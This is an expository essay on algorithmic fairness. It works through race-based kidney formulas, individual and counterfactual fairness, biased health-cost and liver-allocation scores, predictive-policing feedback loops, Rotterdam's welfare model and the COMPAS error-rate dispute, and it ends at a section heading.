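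For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when his eGFR falls to 20. Under the formula, a Black man therefore could not start building up waiting time with the same blood test result that allowed another man to do so. He would have to deteriorate until his eGFR before the race multiplier was 17.3. If that unadjusted figure fell by two points a year, it would take about 16 months to go from 20 to 17.3.

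In September 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that does not use race. It gives the man in the example 19.7, whatever his race.

The new formula shifted errors from one group of patients to another. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, compared both formulas with direct measurements. The old one had overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. As a result, Black patients now tend to qualify for care slightly early and others slightly late. Inker and colleagues got better results by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which narrowed the difference between the groups without using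 race.

Deleting the coefficient did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. In July 2022 the national transplant network banned race-based formulas, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the missing time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years each, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Hospitals had to know which patients were Black to make these corrections, so a hospital that had deleted race from its records in order to ignore it could not have made them.

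Leaving out sex would burden women in one case, and including race burdened Black patients in the other, so a general rule about which columns to delete would get one of the cases wrong.

### Measuring how alike two people are

That leaves the premise that institutions should treat like cases alike. Dwork and colleagues turned it into a precise condition, now known as individual fairness. A decision system $M$ assigns each person a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of admission. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people, meaning how much they differ in the respects that matter for the task, and $D$ is the distance between their probabilities, the system must satisfy

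$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

for every pair. In a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can simply be the difference between the two chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of admission, the other must have between 60% and 80%. The use of chances gets round the problem that Friedler and colleagues found with cut-offs, because an applicant who scores one point less can have a slightly lower chance instead of none.

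The condition only limits differences, so a college that gives everybody the same chance always satisfies it. Within those limits, the college can pursue its own goals, and Dwork and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the policy that best serves those goals.

What the condition allows then depends on $d$. In the previous section's college example, group B's entrance scores were 60 points below group A's at every rank. Suppose 100 points count as a distance of 1, and an applicant from B has 580 while an applicant from A has 640. If the scores measure ability correctly, the two are 0.6 apart, and the college may give the applicant from B a 20% chance of admission and the applicant from A an 80% chance. If the test understates the ability of everyone in B by 60 points, the distance is zero and their chances must be equal. The condition is the same in both cases, so people who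 disagree about whether the college is fair are disagreeing about $d$, which can't be settled mathematically.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally the measure would reflect how similar people really are, but in practice it would be society's best current approximation, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation, and always open to public discussion. They also describe affirmative action as a change to the measure. If unequal schooling has left a group's potential undeveloped, it makes sense to count its strongest members as similar to the strongest members of other groups, even if their test scores differ.

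Publishing the measure would be an improvement, because designers of scoring systems now choose one implicitly. But some abuses would remain possible even with an honest measure. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender in a population where a minority makes up a tenth. Suppose there are 100 people in the minority and 900 others, and that 90 people from each group have poor credit and are far from everybody else on the measure. A lender who dislikes the minority can send a hostile message to all 180 people with poor credit. Doing so treats like cases alike, but it drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the rest.

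### Asking what would have happened to the same person

Kusner and colleagues proposed a test that compares a person with herself instead of with other people. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Write $A$ for the protected characteristic, $X$ for the other recorded features, $U$ for background factors that nobody recorded, and $\hat Y$ for the prediction. The condition is

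$$\Pr[\hat Y_{a} = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a]$$

Here $\hat Y_{a}$ is the prediction for a person with features $x$ in her actual group $a$, and $\hat Y_{a'}$ is her prediction if she were in another group $a'$. For every other group and every value $y$, the two predictions must be equally likely to equal $y$. Her background factors $U$ stay the same, but any feature that group membership influences changes with it. Collier's test at St George's was different because he changed two entries on the form and left the rest alone.

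Calculating the right side requires a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. In the main example of Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accident costs. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The diagram is

$$A \rightarrow X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$$

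where $X$ is how strongly someone prefers red cars, $U$ is aggressiveness and $Y$ is accident cost.

In an invented example, let $A$ be 1 for members of the group, who are half the drivers, and 0 for others. Let $X = 2A + U$, where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the true cost be £500 + £100 × $U$. An insurer that ignores ethnicity and fits a straight line to $X$ alone will charge £500 + £50 × ($X$ − 1). A driver of average aggressiveness ($U$ = 0) pays £550 if he belongs to the group and £450 if he does not.

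To apply the test to a group member with $X = 2$, the insurer first uses the diagram to work out his aggressiveness, which is $2 - 2 = 0$. It then sets $A$ to 0 and recalculates his taste in cars, which also becomes 0. His premium falls from £550 to £450, so the blind formula fails the test.

If the insurer fits the line to both $X$ and $A$, it gets £500 + £100 × $X$ − £200 × $A$. The same driver pays £500 in both worlds, because the ethnicity term subtracts the part of his taste in cars that has nothing to do with his driving. Here the insurer has to use ethnicity to be fair, which is the opposite of what fairness through unawareness recommends.

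This result depends on the diagram. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts arrests from neighbourhood. Segregated housing affects where people live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests. This second effect adds an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, and a formula fitted to both features then fails the test because its prediction still varies with race. The city would have to base its predictions on an estimate of $U$ instead.

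Real data do not come with a causal diagram, so Kusner and colleagues had to assume one when they tested their method by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affect both admission test scores and earlier grades, and that each student has a hidden level of knowledge that is independent of race and sex. Predictions based on estimates of this knowledge had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that ignored race and sex and 0.873 for one that used every variable. The loss of accuracy is small, but the model assumed from the start that knowledge is independent of race, which Friedler and colleagues call the "we're all equal" assumption. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental data generally cannot disprove such assumptions.

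The diagram can also contain a moral judgement about which influences are acceptable. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants to its graduate programmes and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of department as the applicant's own, so they count the overall gap as acceptable. Somebody who thinks schools steer girls away from mathematics could draw the same arrows and mark the path through department choice as unfair.

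Researchers also dispute whether the method achieves anything new. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it amounts to giving every group the same distribution of predictions. They found that two simple methods that preserve the ranking of people within each group outperformed three existing counterfactual algorithms on several data sets. The title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) states the opposite view. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that the two standards coincide when the data reveal the background factors exactly, as in the insurance example, but need not coincide otherwise. Background factors are rarely that easy to recover, so the standards remain different in principle, though a developer may see little difference in practice.

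### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagrams themselves. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that the two are separate, so that someone could change the pattern of choices without changing sex. Causal modelers call this property modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the pattern is part of what sex is as a social status.

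They compare it with religion. A diagram could show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. But such beliefs and practices are what make it Catholicism, so if every Catholic gave them up, Catholicism would not be the same cause with fewer effects. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule does not show what water does without it, because what remains is no longer water.

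Their best argument compares sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel, but this isn't the kind of discrimination that worries people about sex, because attached earlobes do not affect anyone's schooling, career or standing. If they did, rejecting people for them would be a much graver wrong. So the social pattern surrounding sex explains why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong, and a diagram that separates sex from that pattern omits the explanation.

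This objection is not about practical difficulty. In an earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann states that the limits of manipulation are not what is wrong with the approach.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They use "changing someone's race" as shorthand for several more specific changes, such as changing the name on a job application, and they think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) develops this idea. A researcher who sends out CVs that are identical except for the names changes a signal of race, not race itself. Weinberger compares this with listing a genuine painting as a forgery to see how much the price falls. The value of authenticity is a social construct, but the test still shows that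 buyers care about it.

This reply works well for St George's, where the program read an entry for race and Collier changed that entry. It works less well for the invented welfare office, whose model has no entry for ethnicity and responds to the combination of a diploma, a phone and an address. Weinberger accepts that discrimination through indirect proxies is more complicated than the cases he analyses.

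*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that race can be a cause even if it consists partly of things like a person's name and schooling. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though being crimson is what makes it red. Race could likewise be a summary of many lower-level facts, but the summary is useful only if different ways of changing it have similar effects. They may not, since changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV might affect an employer differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. The paper treats whether the effects are similar enough as largely a question for research.

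They also concede that somebody still has to decide what to hold fixed, and that this decision is partly moral. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer had fired a man for being gay. The US Supreme Court's justices disagreed about whom to compare him with, though both sides believed they were changing only his sex. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and found none.

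The two camps are closer than they first appear. In *What is perceived when race is perceived*, the critics say that tests for discrimination are possible but require a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise points out that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) applies some of the criticism. It compares someone who complains of discrimination with people who resemble what she would have been in the other group, including any difference in her income or schooling, rather than with people who share her present income and schooling.

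## Need, merit and risk: how the choice of target and data discriminates

Most people accept the standards "serve the neediest first", "do the most good" and "check the riskiest", none of which mentions race, sex or age. But a computer cannot rank people by need, benefit or risk until someone chooses a target for it to predict and past cases for it to learn from. American hospitals, the British transplant service and the city of Rotterdam each did this for one of these standards, and each resulting score counted against certain groups.

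### Predicting need from cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

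The software did not use race. It used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and its scores were well calibrated to cost for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

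This happened because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. On average, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that each condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then both cost $8,000. Even a perfect prediction of cost would rank them equally, so improving the model's accuracy would not help.

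Everybody in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to relations between patients and doctors. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

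Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the white and Black patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so they were over-represented even before the correction, and an auditor who compared only selection rates would have concluded that the software favoured them.

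The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a hospital does not know in advance. A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data with different targets. All three models below excluded race, and the figures are for the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
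|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the algorithm moderately worse at finding expensive patients. Cost was still a defensible target, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the ten most widely used products. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost would have been closer to their purpose, even for a hospital whose only aim was to save money.

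Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random from the same score bands. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised that share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept its data and training process but replaced future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This reduction was measured in a trial, and putting such a change into the product was still a goal when the paper appeared.

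### Doing the most good with a donated liver

Hospitals that give places to the sickest assume that the sickest will benefit most. The British transplant service tried to predict that benefit directly. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. Since March 2018, a computer has ranked most adults on the national waiting list whenever a liver becomes available from a brain-dead donor. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims are to gain more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

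The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score, which a set of statistical models calculates from 28 characteristics of the donor and the patient. If $T_1$ is how many years the patient would live with this liver and $T_0$ how many without a transplant, the score is in essence

$$\text{TBS} = \mathbb{E}[\min(T_1, 5)] - \mathbb{E}[\min(T_0, 5)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. The formula ignores everything after five years. The developers stopped there because they had data for five years but not for longer.

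For example, a woman of 30 might live 2.5 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a man of 65 might live six months without one and 15 years with one. She would gain 37.5 years and he would gain 14.5. With survival capped at five years, her gain is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 years and his is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so he gets the liver.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the cap also changes what the score measures. Around 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first term is about 4.5 years for most groups. Nearly all the variation comes from the second term, how soon the patient would die without a liver. The service meant to rank people by benefit but ended up ranking them mostly by need, roughly as the old system did.

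Researchers later ran the score on records from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same for the older and younger groups (1,599 and 1,573 days), but predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older patients and 861 days for the younger.

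A patient group warned the service in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that capping survival at five years understated what younger patients stood to gain. The developers kept the cap when they revised the models in 2022. They made the revision because the score had been failing patients with liver cancer, who rarely received livers through it in the first three years.

Defenders of the scheme dispute how badly it treats the young. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. A spokesperson for the transplant service replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. Those transplants show that young patients are not completely excluded, but they could still be at a disadvantage. According to NHS figures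 cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than those over 60.

The main defence is that the scheme saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it has saved more than the system it replaced, though they suspect that part of the improvement comes from sharing livers nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) gives a more mixed picture. In the years since the change, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival a year after transplant did not change significantly. Saving whoever would die soonest is a respectable principle, and someone who holds it may not mind that older patients do better. But it differs from gaining the most years of life, which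 is the principle the public mainly heard about.

The service has since reviewed the scheme. In April 2025 seven patient organisations, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asked it to reconsider the weight given to age, to look beyond five years and to count patients' quality of life while they wait. The last request was for higher priority for people who are suffering now. It differs from the practice in some health systems of multiplying the years gained by the quality of life a patient can expect afterwards, which can push disabled people down the list. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, its response to the draft review that September, the committee recommended an appeals process and a needs-based score that would not use age as an unadjusted variable. In December, Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete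 and would move to implementation. Patients had reason to be wary, because the service had agreed to some earlier changes more than five years before and still not made them.

### Learning only from the people who were checked

The developers of the liver score could not observe how long transplanted patients would have lived without the operation. Similarly, a welfare office has no outcome data for the people it did not investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem.

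When a benefits office trains a model on its past investigations, the way it chose whom to investigate can look like a fact about the claimants. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men on benefits have incorrect claims. The office investigates 100 women because of anonymous tips and finds 60 incorrect claims. It also investigates 100 men picked at random and finds 20. A model trained on these 200 files will treat being a woman as tripling the risk, even if every investigator was honest and careful.

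The distortion arises because the tips contained information the model isn't given. If the office had chosen at random within each sex, it could have investigated five times as many women as men and still estimated both rates correctly on average, though the men's rate would be less precise. To train on reliable records, an office therefore has to check some people at random, which means investigating people nobody suspects.

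### Two districts and ten patrols

A selective record becomes more harmful when an organisation uses it to choose where to look next, because the new findings then join the record. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this with drug offences in Oakland, California, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread across the city, but police had recorded drug offences mainly in a few poor, largely non-white neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then fed the police records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program for forecasting crime. It would have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, exposing Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra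 patrols would find 20% more offences, the forecasts for those places rose further.

Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). An invented example shows the main results. Two areas, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, and a patrol finds 10 offences a month wherever it goes. Because the police used to patrol North more heavily, their records show 60 offences there and 40 in South. Each month they assign their 10 patrols using all the records so far, then add the new findings. The table gives North's share of the recorded offences under four policies.

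| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the worst district | All patrols to the worst district, plus residents' reports | Patrols in proportion, with findings corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Month 1 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 57% |
| Month 2 | 60% | 87% | 72% | 55% |
| Month 3 | 60% | 90% | 73% | 54% |
| Long run | 60% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

If the force divides its patrols in proportion to the records, six go to North and find 60 offences, and four go to South and find 40, so the old error stays the same size. If the force sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, North's records gain 100 offences a month and South's gain none. After three months the records show 360 offences in North and 40 in South, and officers cannot discover that the districts are alike.

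The third policy also counts crimes that residents report, 50 a month in each district. North's record then grows by 150 offences a month and South's by 50, so North's share levels off at 75%. Counting reports slows the loop but doesn't remove the error, and residents of some areas may be more willing than others to call the police.

For the last policy, Ensign and colleagues correct for uneven patrols by discarding a larger share of the findings from more heavily patrolled districts. In the first month the force keeps 40% of North's 60 offences and 60% of South's 40, which is 24 from each, and the shares drift towards equality.

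Dividing patrols in proportion to recorded offences becomes unstable when the districts' actual crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds 20 offences a month in North and 10 in South, and each district starts with 50 recorded offences. On these figures, North's fair share of patrols would be two-thirds. But North's share of the records reaches 60% after one month, 66% after two, 70% after three and 73% after four, and it approaches 100% in the long run. North's records grow faster both because it has more crime and because it has more officers to find it.

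A district's share of recorded crime keeps growing as long as its share of new findings exceeds its share of the old ones. The feedback loop does not run away if enough of the data come from sources that do not depend on patrols, or if the police correct for where they looked and keep sending some officers to every district. The loop may also stop by itself if each extra patrol finds less than the one before or deters the crime it would have recorded, though Ensign and colleagues assume neither effect.

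There is less evidence from actual policing than there is theory. PredPol's makers have said that they do not forecast drug crime, so the Oakland simulation shows what such a program could do with drug-crime records rather than what it did. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported in 2018 on a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. But the analysts were also mapping recorded crime, so both methods could have had the same bias.

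### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017 with a model the consultancy Accenture had helped build. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to show documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

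Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent two years obtaining the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names, in the source code of a file of charts. The data covered roughly 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated. The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, relationship history, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on things like physical appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 decision trees, which are short sequences of questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1.

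The target was whether an investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. The city said it wanted to notice unreported changes in people's circumstances quickly and correct their benefits. A model trained on this target may give high scores to people who struggle with paperwork as readily as to people who cheat. A high score could then be a good reason to offer someone help with a form, but the city used it to select people for investigation.

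To isolate the effect of a characteristic such as sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and compared the scores. They counted a person as flagged if their score would originally have put them in the top tenth. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor rather than good made flagging 2.2 times as likely. Age had the largest effect of any single variable, with the young scoring highest. When the journalists changed several variables at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

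The method also separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of others that accompany it. Parents were over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 among those flagged, but recoding everyone as the parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the over-representation came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as past relationships.

These results show whom the model singled out, but not whether it was wrong about them. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not compare error rates or check whether women broke the rules as often as men with the same score. Some of the imaginary people may also have had combinations of traits that rarely occur. The analysis covers only the version of the model the city used in 2020 and 2021.

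Even the outcomes would have been hard to interpret, because the city had gathered them through tips, themed investigations of particular groups, random checks and the model's own selections. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880, so there was very little data on the group the model rated most harshly. The city retrained the model every year and added the cases it had selected to the training data, which made a feedback loop like the one in policing possible. The random checks could have provided sounder data, but the city mixed them with the rest.

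The model also barely detected risk. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". This poor performance weakens a strong defence of unequal scores, which is that they reflect real differences in risk.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have seen the problem beforehand by examining the list of variables in light of Dutch welfare history, in which officials had long treated single migrant mothers with suspicion. Narayanan and colleagues think that people pay too much attention to lists of inputs and too little to the target. The list did give good grounds for concern, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection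 by language as indirect discrimination. But no one could tell from the list whether each variable would make a person more or less likely to be flagged. Turkish speakers, for example, were under-represented among the people flagged.

Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for over-representation by sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. The city changed the model's variables four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias its own later checks had found.

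### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraudulently claiming childcare allowance. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. An algorithm was responsible for only part of the scandal, which people often cite as a case of algorithmic discrimination.

From 2013 the authority used a learned model to score applications for allowances, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For some years one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced whom officials checked but did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud. Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear.

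Officials also chose targets themselves. They treated the customers of particular childminding agencies as suspects and stopped many families' payments before establishing any wrongdoing. They refused repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. According to van Schie and colleagues, the authority's register of suspected fraudsters recorded details such as a "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques.

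The size of the demands resulted from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the entire allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of its own contribution therefore owed €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

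Removing citizenship from the model would have made the selection of families less discriminatory. But even if the authority had drawn names at random, a family with a missing receipt would still have had to pay everything back.

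## Why measures of equal treatment conflict

The journalists who studied Rotterdam's model had no error rates to compare, but reporters in the United States had them for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The reporters and the program's makers drew opposite conclusions from the same figures, though both sides' calculations were correct.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or officials fill in from criminal records, and none is about race. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used these scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. They counted a defendant as reoffending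 if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and they treated any score of 5 or more as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally predictive for both races. About six in ten flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend, according to figures that ProPublica had also published.

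Both calculations start with the number of defendants COMPAS wrongly flagged, which was 805 black defendants and 349 white defendants. ProPublica divided the 805 by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 black defendants the program flagged, which gives 37%. For white defendants, ProPublica's calculation gives 23% and Northpointe's gives 41%.

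*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the reporters misapplied their two-year cut-off, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the positive predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

A harder problem is that both sides had to use arrests as a proxy for crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that American police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug use. Some people counted as "false positives" may therefore have committed crimes that nobody recorded, and part of the difference in base rates may come from policing.

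### Three definitions of equal treatment

A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition that a model's decisions or errors must meet across groups. In the notation used here, $\hat Y = 1$ means that the system flags a person, $Y = 1$ means that the person has the outcome, $S$ is the person's score, and $A$ is the person's group.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b)$$

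COMPAS fails the test of demographic parity, with 59% against 35%. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) writes that demographic parity suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

Equalised odds requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a flag, whichever group they belong to:

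$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

This means equal false positive rates for $y = 0$ and equal false negative rates for $y = 1$. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated both.

In the same notation, calibration is the condition

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = b) \quad \text{for every } s$$

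A stricter version adds that this chance must equal the score itself.

Northpointe's measure was predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values. It resembles calibration, but a calibrated score can fail it. Suppose a court flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and the flagged people all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the thresholds in dispute, but that its error rates differed at every threshold she tried.

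### How base rates force the error rates apart

Chouldechova showed that this pattern was no accident. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The number who have the outcome is $pN$, and the system correctly flags $pN(1 - \text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome then gives the false positive rate:

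$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, including a judge's. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the flags are never wrong.

Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

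| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly left alone | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. A court could lower that group's false positive rate to 5% by wrongly flagging only 25 people. But to keep 80% of flags correct, it could then correctly flag only 100 people, and would miss 400 of the 500 who will reoffend. Alternatively, the court could raise the other group's false positive rate to 20% by flagging 120 more people who will not reoffend. The error rates would then match, but only half of the flags in that group would be correct, and nobody in the group with the higher base rate would be better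 off.

By the same formula, most of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. If white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 23%, still far below the 45% for black defendants.

### The theorem for scores

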